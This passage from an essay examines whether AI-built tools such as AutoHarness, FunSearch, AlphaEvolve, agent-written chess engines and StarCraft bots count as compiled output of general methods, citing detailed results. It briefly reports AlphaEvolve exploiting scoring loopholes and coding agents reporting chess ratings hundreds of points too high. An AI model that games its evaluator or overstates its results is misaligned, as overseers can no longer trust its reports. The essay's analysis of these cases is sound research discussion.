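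Partial evaluation is the strictest of these methods. Take a general program $p$ with two inputs: $s$, which stays fixed, and $d$, which changes with each use. A partial evaluator carries out in advance every step of $p$ that depends only on $s$. It leaves a residual program $p_s$, which satisfies

$$p_s(d) = p(s, d) \quad \text{for every } d.$$

For example, a general program might compute $x^n$ by multiplying in a loop and counting the rounds. If $n$ is always 3, the partial evaluator can unroll the loop, drop the counter and leave $x \cdot x \cdot x$. The residual program runs faster but can't compute any other power.

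In 1971 Yoshihiko Futamura described compiling as a case of partial evaluation. Here the general program is an interpreter, which reads another program and carries out its instructions one at a time. Suppose a tiny interpreter handles only "double" and "add", and its fixed input is the list "double, add 3, double". Normally it would fetch each instruction, check which kind it is and apply it to a number $x$. The partial evaluator does the fetching and checking in advance, which leaves only the arithmetic, $2(2x + 3)$. Both versions turn 5 into 26, but the specialised one no longer needs the list or the interpreter. Specialising an interpreter to one program therefore produces a compiled version of that program, a result known as the first Futamura projection.

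A language model that plays a game directly is a little like the interpreter. It takes the fixed rules and the changing position and works out a move. A specialist system would be a residual program in the strict sense if it always made the model's own move with less computation. No AI-written tool discussed so far meets that standard. The model that builds the tool does not derive it from its own weights, and nothing guarantees that the model and the tool would ever choose the same move.

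Distillation drops the guarantee and trains a small model only to imitate a larger one's outputs closely. The term fits a builder that trains a small network on its own answers, but it does not fit Weng's Breakout program, because the agent was trying to raise the score rather than make the program play as the language model would have.

Specialist systems are partly like caches, which store results so that nobody has to compute them again. The builder does the heavy computation once, and the tool then repeats the work with little computation. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) surveys code that agents write, run, revise and keep, such as tests and reusable skills. One early example is Voyager, a Minecraft agent that saved working code in a library and reused it. If a cached result is deleted, the only loss is the work of computing it again. But a cache returns only what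 the original computation would have returned, and many specialist systems do better than their builder does alone.

A workable definition therefore has to be looser than partial evaluation. A specialist system is compiled output if a general process makes it from a description of the task and an evaluator, stores in it whatever the task needs at run time, and could make an equally good one again. With that definition, the argument for the compiled-output reading goes like this:

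1. The builder is general, since one model can write tools for many unrelated tasks.
2. Learning and search produce the tool.
3. People can delete the tool and have the builder make another.
4. Better builders write better tools.
5. So the general method does the real work, and the bitter lesson stands.

### AutoHarness

In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested a modest builder, Gemini-2.5-Flash, on many games. In a chess competition between language models, 78% of Gemini-2.5-Flash's losses came from illegal moves. Programmers often prevent such failures by writing a harness for each game, but Lou and colleagues had the model write the harness.

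For each game, the model writes one function that proposes a move and another that checks whether a move is legal. The code then plays ten copies of the game for up to 1,000 steps, stopping when it makes an illegal move or crashes. The system returns up to five of the failures to the model, along with the old code. The model revises both functions if the checker approved a move that the game rejected, but only the proposing function if the checker correctly flagged the move. The system keeps earlier versions in a tree and chooses which one to refine next using Thompson sampling, which favours versions with a good record but sometimes tries others.

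The games came from TextArena, a collection that includes chess, Sudoku and blackjack. Lou and colleagues left out nine games played in free-form text, and they removed lists of available moves so that the code could not copy them. In new test runs, the code made no illegal moves in any of the remaining 145 games. On the 32 games they studied more closely, the model needed 14.5 rounds of refinement on average, though chess took 64.

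In the version that Lou and colleagues studied most, the language model still chooses the moves and the code only rejects illegal ones. With this harness, Gemini-2.5-Flash won 56.3% and lost 38.2% of its matches against the larger Gemini-2.5-Pro across 16 two-player games. On 16 one-player games, it averaged a reward of 0.745, compared with 0.707 for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 0.673 for Gemini-2.5-Flash without the harness. However, the combination was less reliable than the code in the 145-game test. It made some illegal moves in 7 of the 16 one-player games, and its rate of legal moves was lowest in the Fifteen Puzzle, at 96.6%.

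Lou and colleagues then removed the language model from run time. They asked it for code that plays the whole game, and scored each version with

$$H = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the code makes an illegal move,} \\ 0.5 + 0.5\,r & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $r$ is the game's reward, between 0 and 1. After an average of 89.4 rounds per game, the code policies reached an average reward of 0.870 on the 16 one-player games. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-High, which reasons at length before each move, averaged 0.844. GPT-5.2 without that reasoning averaged 0.635.

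The averages hide a wide spread. The code and GPT-5.2-High both earned the full reward in eight games, and differed in the other eight:

| Game | Gemini-2.5-Flash alone (the builder) | Code policy | GPT-5.2-High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg Jump | 0.325 | 1.000 | 0.429 |
| Fifteen Puzzle | 0.107 | 0.597 | 0.183 |
| 2048 | 0.215 | 0.912 | 0.745 |
| Sokoban | 0.700 | 0.850 | 0.867 |
| Secretary | 0.550 | 0.750 | 0.800 |
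| Minesweeper | 0.637 | 0.940 | 1.000 |
| Blackjack | 0.410 | 0.410 | 0.480 |
| Bandit | 0.398 | 0.459 | 1.000 |

The code won three games and lost five, so its higher average depends on large margins in a few puzzles. Without Peg Jump, GPT-5.2-High would lead by 0.872 to 0.861. To save money, Lou and colleagues ran GPT-5.2-High only five times per game, compared with 20 times for the code, so GPT-5.2-High's scores are noisier. These results suggest that code from a cheap model roughly matched a much stronger model that reasons through every move.

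The trials of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-High cost about $640 in total, while the code cost almost nothing to run. These figures exclude the cost of writing the code.

*AutoHarness* supports the claims that the builder is general and that a search produces the tools. It does not test whether better builders write better tools, because Lou and colleagues used only one builder. They also did not attempt pure code policies for two-player games, where good play often requires searching through the opponent's possible replies at run time. They plan to distil the finished game experts back into the language model. If that works, the specialist systems would become training data for the general one, which is the opposite of what we would expect on the return reading.

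### Tools that outperform their builder

The table also shows why "compiled" is an awkward word here. The code beat its builder in nine of the 16 games and tied with it in the other seven. A compiler makes a program faster but otherwise leaves its behaviour alone. If a compiled program gave better answers than its source code, that would be a bug. So if a tool can do what its builder can't, it seems that the ability wasn't compiled from the builder.

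The code for Minesweeper suggests a partial answer. Each number on the board counts the mines in the neighbouring cells. The program begins near the centre, then deduces from the numbers which cells are mines and which are safe. If a number, minus the mines already found beside it, equals the count of unknown cells beside it, all those cells must be mines. The program also compares pairs of numbers. If every unknown cell beside one number also lies beside another, and both have the same number of mines left to find, the extra cells beside the second number must be safe. When no deduction works, the program estimates the risk of each cell and opens the least dangerous.

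Experienced players know these rules, and the model had evidently learned them too, since it wrote them down. Yet its own score was only 0.637, and 11% of its moves in Minesweeper were illegal. It has probably learned how to play but makes mistakes when it has to apply the rules to a whole board, move after move. A person who makes mistakes in long division can still write a program that divides correctly. In cases like this, the code reliably applies knowledge the model already had, so "compiled" is a reasonable description. The program also assumes that the board contains ten mines, with a comment that this is a common set-up, which looks much more like recall than discovery.

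That answer can't cover a tool that contains knowledge no person or model had beforehand. Google DeepMind has built two systems that produce such tools.

### FunSearch: a million samples and a strict evaluator

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) introduced the earlier system, FunSearch, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, and applied it to problems including cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points, no three on a line, in an $n$-dimensional grid where each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2 and arithmetic wraps round after 2. Mathematicians want to find the largest possible cap set for each $n$, and they knew its exact size only up to six dimensions.

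The researchers wrote most of the program. It starts with an empty set and keeps adding the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line. FunSearch had to find only the function that assigns priorities, starting from one that gave every point the same priority. At each step, FunSearch shows a language model two of the better functions found so far, in order of score, and asks for a next version. It runs the new function and, unless it fails, stores it with its score. The stored programs are kept in separate groups called islands, so that one mediocre idea doesn't dominate the search. Every four hours, FunSearch clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a good program from one of the remaining islands.

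After about a million samples from the model, this process found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. FunSearch also improved on standard rules for bin packing, where a program must place items as they arrive, using as few bins as possible. The usual "best fit" rule puts each item in the bin with the least room that can still hold it. FunSearch's rule does that only when the fit is very tight, and otherwise chooses a bin with more space, which avoids leaving small gaps that would stay empty. On the largest test, with 100,000 items, FunSearch's rule used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% more for best fit.

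The model contributed little of this by itself. Romera-Paredes and colleagues regard it as a source of varied, valid programs "with occasionally interesting ideas", and think it made little use of the information about the problem. They also found that the results did not depend much on which model they used, provided it had trained on enough code. The builder could not have already had a record cap set, so the search must have found it, with the evaluator picking out small improvements from a huge number of attempts.

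Still, the model made the search practical, even though it did not supply the answer. Older methods of evolving programs need people with knowledge of the domain to design the permitted edits for each problem. A language model has learned from human code what a sensible edit looks like.

### AlphaEvolve: a better builder in the same kind of loop

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the successor to FunSearch, relied more heavily on the builder. It used the Gemini 2.0 models to edit whole files of up to hundreds of lines, whereas FunSearch had evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve needed thousands of samples instead of millions. The loop is otherwise similar. The system selects earlier programs, puts them in a prompt with their scores and any background information, asks a model for changes, then tests and stores the changed program.

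AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49, and nobody had improved on that in this setting for 56 years. AlphaEvolve was also tested on more than 50 mathematical problems, where it matched the best known constructions on about 75% and beat them on about 20%. In 11 dimensions, for instance, it found a way for 593 spheres to touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping, one more than the previous record.

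Google also put some of AlphaEvolve's tools to work. One is a formula that helps to assign computing jobs to machines in its data centres. Let $c$ be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job needs, and $m$ the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right),$$

and the scheduler prefers machines with higher scores. The two fractions are smallest when $c$ and $m$ are equal. If a job would take 20% of both resources, the machine scores −2.4. If it would take 10% of the processor capacity and 40% of the memory, the machine scores −4.75. The formula therefore steers jobs away from machines where they would use up the memory and leave processors idle. Across Google's machines it recovered an average of 0.7% of computing resources that would otherwise have gone to waste. Novikov and colleagues report that it performed better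 than a deep reinforcement learning approach and was easier to understand and debug.

AlphaEvolve found the formula by starting from the rule Google already used and testing changes to it in a simulator, with records of past workloads. A scheduling expert could have written the same formula, but AlphaEvolve didn't reach it the way an expert would, so the result supports knowledge engineering less than it seems to.

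Novikov and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to measure what each contributed. Without evolution, the model received the same starting program every time and could not build on earlier successes, and the results got much worse on both matrix multiplication and the touching spheres. Results on both problems also got worse without background information in the prompt. On matrix multiplication, they got worse when the system used only a small language model or could change only one function. The full results therefore required both the search and the builder.

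Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) later applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, mostly in a "search mode". In this mode, the language model writes a program that searches for a good construction. The evaluator runs the program for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and scores it by the best construction it finds. One slow call to the model can thus lead to millions of fast trials. Programs that make large changes tend to do well early on, and later ones specialise in fine adjustments. The model may therefore never have represented anything like the final construction.

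### Does "compiled from the search" rescue the reading?

A defender of the compiled-output reading can reply that the tool is compiled from the whole general process of builder, search and evaluator, not from the builder alone. The tool stores what the three found together. Rerunning the whole process for every new job would give results about as good, but far more slowly. The equation for partial evaluation then roughly holds, with the whole process as $p$.

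This reply works well for cap sets. The definition of a cap set already determines how large the largest one is, just as the rules of chess determine the best move in any position. Mathematicians had all the information they needed but lacked the computation, which FunSearch supplied. Sutton praises search as much as learning, so a discovery that comes mostly from search still fits the bitter lesson.

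The reply weakens the original claim that a general *learner* is the real method. If swapping the language model hardly changed FunSearch's results, the learner was useful but the search contributed more to the results. The "compiled output" label also fits nearly everything, since even PUFF's rules were the stored result of engineers' work with a physiologist. The label is informative only if the general method, rather than the people around it, supplied what makes the tool good.

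People contributed a lot in some of these cases. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also used FunSearch to study how fast cap sets can grow as the number of dimensions rises. The search first raised a lower bound on the growth rate from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning program, noticed that it treated groups of coordinates symmetrically, and restricted the search to symmetric solutions. This raised the bound to 2.2202, which accounted for most of the total improvement.

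A hint can matter just as much. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for small Nikodym sets, collections of points in a finite grid that satisfy a condition about lines. For a grid of $q \times q$ points, where $q$ is the square of a prime, it first found sets smaller than the full grid by only about $q \log q$ points. When they ran the experiment again and mentioned that sets smaller by about $q^{3/2}$ points were possible, without explaining how to construct them, AlphaEvolve immediately found sets smaller by an amount proportional to $q^{3/2}$. More generally, they found that it always did much better when the user was an expert in the problem.

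Outside literature helps for a similar reason. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) compared a search that relied on the model's internal knowledge with one that could also look up research. On a task of predicting molecular properties, the score rose from 0.791 to 0.797 without the research and to 0.815 with it. The version without research found its best program in the first generation, and more search did not make up for the ideas the model lacked.

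Accounts differ widely on how much work people do to set up the search. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours per problem. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. The amount of work probably depends on the problem. A mathematician can often define a good construction in a line, while a scientist may learn what to ask for only after seeing the system produce something useless. Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, describe such optimisation loops as brittle in practice because so much depends on how the engineer sets them up. Only 9% of the agents they surveyed used any automated optimisation.

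Describing specialist systems as "compiled from the search" is convincing for cap sets and similar problems, where the evaluator is short and the answer is long. It is less convincing where experts spend months shaping the evaluator, because much of the domain knowledge then enters through the scoring rules.

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, takes the comparison further. According to *Inspectable substrate, not supervision, defeats the blackbox problem*, he considers sufficiently advanced agentic coding to be essentially machine learning. Agents adjust a codebase until it satisfies a specification and its tests, and people then deploy it without reading it, just as they ignore the individual weights of a neural network. Chollet expects the usual failures of machine learning to follow, such as code that overfits its tests or relies on shortcuts that stop working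 elsewhere. If he is right, a specialist system is a trained model in the form of code, and being written in code does not make it a return to hand-engineering.

*Inspectable substrate, not supervision, defeats the blackbox problem* objects that people and language models can read code, compare versions and test single functions, which they can't do with individual weights. The symmetry in FunSearch's program shows why this matters, since it would have been harder to find in a list of weights. But Georgiev and colleagues note that the programs from AlphaEvolve's search mode are hard to interpret, although people can study the constructions those programs find. Chollet's comparison therefore fits some generated code better than other code, and it becomes more accurate when people stop reading what the agents write.

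### Three tests

Whether a particular tool is compiled output is partly an empirical question, and three experiments would help to answer it.

#### Delete the tool and regenerate it

The experimenter deletes the code and notes and gives the same builder the original task, evaluator and budget. If the new tools are regularly as good as the old one, the general process can replace it, which makes it compiled output by the definition above. If they are much worse, something unrepeatable went into the original, perhaps a person's insight or good luck.

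FunSearch gives a mixed result on this test. On admissible sets, the structures behind the improved growth bound, every run beat the previous record, and 60% of runs on one version found a set of the maximum size. But only 4 of 140 runs found the cap set with 512 points. At that rate, someone who lost the program would need about 100 new runs for a 95% chance of getting it back, so a backup copy is worth keeping. The symmetric solutions would fail a strict version of the test, because the researchers directed the search toward them only after spotting the symmetry.

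FunSearch's programs have been public since 2023, so a newer model given this test today may have read them in training and could reproduce them from memory. A fair test needs an unpublished tool or a builder that finished training before the tool existed.

#### Swap in a stronger builder

In this test, the experimenter changes only the model and keeps the evaluator and the amount of search the same. If the general learner is mainly responsible for the quality of the tools, a better model should produce better tools. Garnier and colleagues found large differences of this kind between agents that wrote flow controllers, and Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve improved with better models. FunSearch is the exception, perhaps because a million samples left little room for a better model to improve the results.

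Georgiev and colleagues compared a weaker model with a stronger one on a problem about inequalities. The weaker model cost about 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token, but needed only about twice as many calls. The cheapest way to beat the published record was to run it many times, for a few dollars in total. On the harder Nikodym problem, the weaker model never found the most elaborate constructions. Search seems to replace some of the builder's ability on easy problems, but less of it on hard ones. Adding a cheaper model to the mix sometimes beat using strong models alone, apparently because it added variety.

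*CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same type, shows a similar pattern with different models. Using Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model, it slightly beat AlphaEvolve's published results on two problems about packing circles into a square, but fell short on packing circles into a rectangle and hexagons into a larger hexagon. With Gemini 2.5 models as the builder, it equalled AlphaEvolve on the rectangle and came close on the hexagons, but gained nothing on the squares. There may have been nothing left to gain on the squares, so when changing the builder brings no improvement, the result is hard to interpret without knowing how far the tool is from the best possible one.

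#### Remove the evaluator

In the last experiment, the builder has one attempt to make a tool, with no scores, test runs or error messages. If the tool is still good, its content must come from what the builder had learned or could work out, which is the case closest to ordinary compiling. If it is useless, the search must have supplied the content of the tools built with feedback.

The number of rounds in *AutoHarness* gives a rough idea of what would happen without feedback. The builder needed only one step to produce legal moves in Peg Jump and Lights Out, so feedback can't have contributed much. Chess took 64 steps, and a small version of the board game Breakthrough took 136. These figures are for legal moves only, and code that plays well took longer to write. Pereira and colleagues ran a milder version of this test when they withheld the counterexamples from their builder, and its planning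 heuristics got much worse. The experiment is unnecessary for the cap set, because a search that can't tell 512 points from 400 has no way to keep the better program.

A flawed evaluator can be as harmful as no evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in their scoring. Some problems required a function to be positive everywhere, but the evaluator checked it only at selected points, and AlphaEvolve found functions that were positive at those points but not everywhere. On a problem about cylinders that must all touch one another, scoring by distance worked better than counting contacts because it rewarded near misses. AlphaEvolve was the builder in both cases, so the difference came from what people had chosen to measure.

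The evaluator is the weakest part of the case for compiled output. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments, since AlphaEvolve can't score those automatically, and Fu and colleagues list evaluator adequacy as an open problem for code-writing agents. Until AI builders can produce reliable evaluators themselves, people in many fields will still have to define what counts as a good tool, even if a general method can make it.

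## Game-playing programs as a test: chess and StarCraft

The rules of a game already define who wins, so nobody has to spend months working out what an evaluator should reward. Games are therefore a good place to examine how much of a specialist system's strength comes from each of stored knowledge, search during play, learning beforehand, and faster hardware. If the return reading is right, most of the strength should come from stored knowledge. If the compiled-output reading is right, most of it should come from learning and search, even when the finished program looks like a file of rules.

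Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. A player rated $R$ who meets an opponent rated $R_o$ should score, on average,

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_o - R)/400}},$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 200 points is worth about three-quarters of the available score, and a lead of 400 is worth ten elevenths. The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so a rating means little outside the group of players it came from. A chess website, a list of engines and a researcher's own tournament may all use Elo and still give the same player different numbers.

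### Language models choosing their own moves

Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Chess*, had more than 50 language models play chess directly. On each turn, a model could ask for the board, ask for a list of legal moves, or make a move. It did not have to remember the rules or the earlier moves.

The first opponent picked its moves at random. Models that reason at length before answering beat it in 45% of games on average, and the other models beat it in 0.7%. The models without long reasoning lost 72% of their games by breaking the instructions, for example by repeatedly choosing an invalid action, so most of their games did not test skill. Only OpenAI's o3, at medium effort, won all 30 of its games.

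Kolasani and colleagues then matched the better models against Dragon 1, a chess engine with adjustable strength. At low reasoning effort, o3 reached about 758 Elo on a scale based on Chess.com games, slightly above the average player there and far below a master. General models have improved a great deal since o3, so this figure is a poor guide to how the newest ones play.

In *Code Synthesis for Improving Agentic Decision Making*, a talk on work at Google DeepMind, Murphy (2026) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro still made illegal chess moves even though its training data included material chosen for chess. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash made legal moves 84% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would make 40 legal moves in a row in fewer than one game in a thousand.

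These results fit poorly with the compiled-output reading. A defender can answer that writing a chess program is something a general model can do, but then the model gets credit both when it plays well and when it has to write a separate program to play for it.

### Chess engines written by coding agents

In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, Acher and Jézéquel (2026) asked Claude Code and Codex to write whole chess engines. The agents produced 34 engines in 17 programming languages between February and April 2026. Acher could report errors or ask for a higher rating, but did not suggest chess techniques.

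The best engine, written in Java, reached 2,096 ± 132 Elo against five reference opponents, and the median engine was between 1,400 and 1,700. The best engine's rating is some 1,300 points above o3's 758. The two ratings come from different groups of opponents, but the gap is too large for that alone to explain. However, later models from Anthropic and OpenAI built the engines, and the gap doesn't show how well those models would have played by themselves. *AutoHarness* is better evidence on whether a model's program plays better than the model, because it compared one model with its own code.

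All the engines in mainstream languages use alpha-beta search. Such an engine tries each of its legal moves, then each reply, then each answer to that reply, down to some depth. It scores the final positions and assumes that each side will choose its best move. Alpha-beta saves time by skipping branches that cannot change the decision. Suppose the engine has found a move that leaves the game level, then tries another and finds that the opponent's first reply wins a knight. It can drop the second move without checking the other replies, because they cannot raise its score.

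If every position has $b$ legal moves and the engine looks $d$ half-moves ahead (a half-move is one move by one side), a full search reaches $b^d$ final positions. For even $d$, alpha-beta needs only

$$2b^{d/2} - 1$$

of them if it always tries the best move first. With 35 legal moves and a depth of six, that reduces 1.8 billion positions to about 86,000. No engine orders its moves perfectly, so programmers add rules such as trying the capture of a valuable piece by a cheap one first. A rule like that is chess knowledge, but its job is to make the search cheaper.

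#### Why slow languages limit strength

The fastest C engine examined about 4.2 million positions a second, compared with 42,000 for Python and 20,000 for Ruby. Even with perfect move ordering, a hundredfold advantage in speed adds only two or three half-moves of search depth. The extra depth helps most when an engine searches very little. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports one set of measurements in which halving an engine's search from about 8,500 positions per move lowered its rating by 335 points, while halving it from 273,000 lowered it by only 53.

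Acher and Jézéquel tested the effect of language by having an agent translate the best Java engine. The Rust version reached a rating of 1,922 and the COBOL version 1,404. Both used the same chess design, so the gap of about 520 points came mostly from how well each language could run it. Brainfuck is the extreme case, with eight instructions and no direct way to look up a square on the board. One Brainfuck engine looks three half-moves ahead and takes more than 30 seconds per move.

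But one of the Ruby engines reached 1,753, while the two C engines reached 1,440 and 1,402. So speed limits how strong an engine can be, and many of the engines were far below that limit.

The evaluator was at least part of the trouble. The agents rated their own engines using too few games, played too fast, and most of the inflated ratings were 200 to 1,100 points too high. The assembly-language engine's agent rated it at 2,481, but its actual rating was 1,403. The agents used the same faulty ratings to decide which changes to keep and when to stop. Acher and Jézéquel restarted work on one of the C engines with the same model, changing only the rating method to use games against two properly rated opponents. The engine's rating rose from 1,415 to 1,798, for about $30. (The 1,415 comes from a fit that also includes games between the agents' engines.) This was a single run, but the gain is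 large given that the model and programming language stayed the same.

#### What the agents already knew

The prompts contained no chess knowledge, but the engines contain a lot of it. Acher and Jézéquel examined 26 versions of quiescence search, which follows a series of captures to its end so that the engine doesn't stop halfway and wrongly count a piece as won. All 26 followed the same five steps. Nineteen called one step "stand pat", a term from the Chess Programming Wiki. Eleven skipped captures that looked too small to matter, and all eleven used a threshold between 9 and 9.5 pawns, the value given in the wiki.

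An audit classed 27 of the agents' 29 main engines as written from scratch. Of the other two, one used a Rust library for the rules of chess, and one was supposed to be written in CSS but used a Python library to handle the chess in its early drafts. The two Rust engines by one agent differed from each other in design, as did the two Java engines by different agents. The agents had evidently learned the standard methods well enough to implement them in almost any language.

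This is good evidence for the return reading. The engines contain explicit human knowledge, and the typical engine in a mainstream language cost about $40 in model use at standardised prices. But much of that knowledge concerns how to search, and alpha-beta works in many games besides chess. The engines are also weak by the standards of computer chess, so they are little evidence that hand-written rules can again compete with trained networks.

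The compiled-output reading explains the range of languages more easily, since one general builder wrote engines in all of them. Its idea that a tool is replaceable is harder to defend. Java engines ranged from 1,509 to 2,096, so anyone who deleted the best one and asked for another might well get a much worse engine. The agents' reliance on published methods also counts against this reading.

### A 1996 computer with modern software

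Chess programs have improved by well over a thousand rating points since 1996. *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov* (Carlini, 2026) used a real 200 MHz Pentium Pro with 64 MB of memory to determine how much of that improvement came from faster machines. Language models wrote the engines' software, starting from code written by people, so these engines are also AI-built specialist systems.

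Carlini started with Crafty, a competitive engine from 1996, and ran it on the Pentium and on a modern Ryzen 7. Carlini then added modern methods to Crafty and ran that version on the Pentium. Carlini also ported Stockfish, today's strongest engine, to the Pentium, first with only the changes needed to make it run and then with adjustments for the older processor.

| Engine and computer | Elo at 1 second per move | Elo at 10 seconds per move |
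|---|---|---|
| 1996 Crafty, Pentium Pro | 1,999 ± 90 | 2,383 ± 77 |
| 1996 Crafty, Ryzen 7 | 2,614 ± 97 | — |
| Crafty with modern methods, Pentium Pro | 2,718 ± 34 | 2,974 ± 74 |
| Stockfish, basic port, Pentium Pro | 2,496 ± 64 | 2,940 ± 76 |
| Stockfish, tuned port, Pentium Pro | 2,846 ± 35 | 3,109 ± 79 |

A modern engine on the Pentium played 100 games against the 1996 version of Crafty on modern hardware. The modern engine won 78, drew 17 and lost 5, which corresponds to a lead of about 320 Elo points.

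#### How the 1,335 points divide

Carlini credits better programming with 720 of the 1,335 points gained, or 54%. In the table, modern methods raised Crafty from 1,999 to 2,718 at one second per move, a gain of 719. The modern processor raised the original Crafty from 1,999 to 2,614, a gain of 615. The two gains add up to 1,335, allowing for rounding.

So the total is the sum of two improvements measured separately from the same starting point. Adding them assumes that neither affects the other, in which case Crafty with both would be rated about 3,334. But increasing the thinking time from one second to ten added 384 points to the old Crafty and only 256 to the modernised one. Likewise, the modern methods added 719 points at one second and only 591 at ten. The error ranges are wide enough that this difference could be chance, but there is no good reason to expect Elo gains to add up exactly.

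The claim that programming contributed the *majority* is also uncertain. Both gains start from the same 1,999, so comparing them means comparing 2,718 with 2,614. The difference is 104 points, with an uncertainty of about 103 if the two errors are independent. I would read the result as programming contributing roughly half over the 30 years.

Some of the methods Carlini added improve the engine's search rather than its chess knowledge. With late-move reductions, for example, the engine searches less deeply on moves it has ranked low. Points gained this way hardly count against the bitter lesson.

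The Stockfish results also show how closely methods and hardware depend on each other. At one second per move on the Pentium, the basic port of Stockfish, today's best engine, was over 200 points weaker than the modernised Crafty. At ten seconds, it had almost caught up. Tuning it for the old processor added 350 points at one second and 169 at ten. Stockfish's developers designed it for fast computers, and some of its strength appears only on them.

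The tuning supports the return reading, because hardly anyone would have paid programmers to optimise a chess engine for a 30-year-old machine, and AI made the job cheap. The rest of the work supports it less, since the language models were adapting designs that people had spent decades improving. The models also started from finished engines written by people, which is a problem for the compiled-output reading because a general process did not produce the whole tool.

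### NNUE: chess knowledge or stored computation?

One of the modern methods in Carlini's Crafty is an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE), which replaces the hand-written function that scores positions. Programmers introduced NNUE for shogi, or Japanese chess, in 2018, and *PAWN* (2026) describes how it then brought learned evaluation to chess engines that use alpha-beta search. Stockfish adopted it in 2020. Its estimated rating has risen from 2,747 for the original version to 3,692 for Stockfish 18, although NNUE accounts for only part of the gain.

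Alpha-beta search needs to score a huge number of positions, and an ordinary neural network would be too slow. NNUE avoids most of the work because one move changes very little on the board. In a simple version, each combination of a piece and a square has its own list of learned numbers, $w$. The first layer adds up the lists for all the pieces on the board:

$$h = \beta + \sum_{i \in P} w_i,$$

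where $P$ is the set of piece-and-square combinations in the position and $\beta$ is a fixed list of learned numbers. If a knight moves from f3 to e5 without capturing anything, the engine doesn't need to repeat the sum. It computes

$$h' = h - w_{\text{knight, f3}} + w_{\text{knight, e5}}.$$

A few small layers then turn the result into a score. People chose this design, but the network's weights come from training on positions that a stronger or slower system has scored. Stockfish's developers, for instance, use evaluations from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero that learned by playing against itself.

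Carlini presents the Pentium experiment as a test of what was possible in 1996 "if only we knew more at the time". For NNUE, the answer depends on what we imagine sending back to 1996. Given only a description of NNUE, a programmer would still have had to use 1996 computers to produce and score the training positions and train the network. The programmer could have used a finished network straight away, but producing that network took a great deal of later computation.

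The idea of NNUE therefore counts as knowledge, while its trained weights count as earlier computation. Carlini's 720 points include both. The experiment shows how strong a chess program can be when it runs on a 1996 machine, but building that program took computation from after 1996. This favours the compiled-output reading, because the network stores what a general learning method found. Sethi's *Why Stockfish is So Good* reports that Stockfish's developers deleted their hand-written evaluation in 2023, which is much what Sutton would have predicted. The return reading still has some support in the rest of the engine, where people's rules for ordering and skipping moves remain important.

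#### AI builders can use networks too

The agents in Acher and Jézéquel's study were free to train an evaluation network, but only one engine clearly included one (NNUE). Acher and Jézéquel think a typical session was too short for it. So the agents mostly chose rules even when networks were allowed, though perhaps only because rules were less work.

Engines built under closer direction have gone further. *Rexigon chess* (2025) describes an engine whose developer used a tool based on Claude 3.5, adding one technique at a time and testing each. The engine scored positions with simple tables of piece values and reached about 2,400 on the scale of the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), a widely used set of engine ratings. *Sable 1.6* (Hogarth, 2026) announces an engine at about 3,200 on the same scale, built in about a week with code by Claude and a neural evaluation network (NNUE) that Hogarth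 trained. Both ratings are the developers' own estimates. The 800-point gap can't all be due to NNUE, because the builders and much else also differed, but the strongest AI-written engine discussed here is the one with a learned evaluation.

An agent can also write the whole learning system. *Frontier Coding Agents Now Implement AlphaZero in Three Hours*, a summary of an April 2026 experiment, describes agents that had three hours to build an AlphaZero-style program for Connect Four. Playing first, Claude Opus 4.7's program beat a perfect solver in seven of eight trials, while no other agent's program won more than two. The first player can always win Connect Four with perfect play, so in those seven games the program never gave up its winning position. It is hard to call this a return to knowledge engineering, because the agent wrote a program that learned how to play through training.

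### StarCraft bots written in an hour

StarCraft: Brood War is harder than chess to reduce to search, because players gather resources, build bases and command armies at the same time, and cannot see most of what the opponent is doing. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) gave nine language models one hour each, without internet access, to write a C++ program, or bot, that plays the game. They started with a bot that only mined resources, the source code of three demonstration bots, and libraries for simulating combat and analysing maps. During the hour, they could play practice games and read reports on them.

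Each model did this five times. McPheeters then played every finished bot 18 times against each of the three demonstration bots and ten competitive bots written by people. GPT-6 Astra came first, and GPT-6.1 Sol came second at little more than a tenth of the cost. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 nearly tied for third, winning between 37% and 39% of their games.

GPT-6 Astra won only 7% of its games (about 19 of 270) against the three best human-written bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain. It had only an hour to write a bot, while the people who wrote those three had no such limit. On the other hand, McPheeters used only three two-player maps, and says that real bot tournaments are significantly harder.

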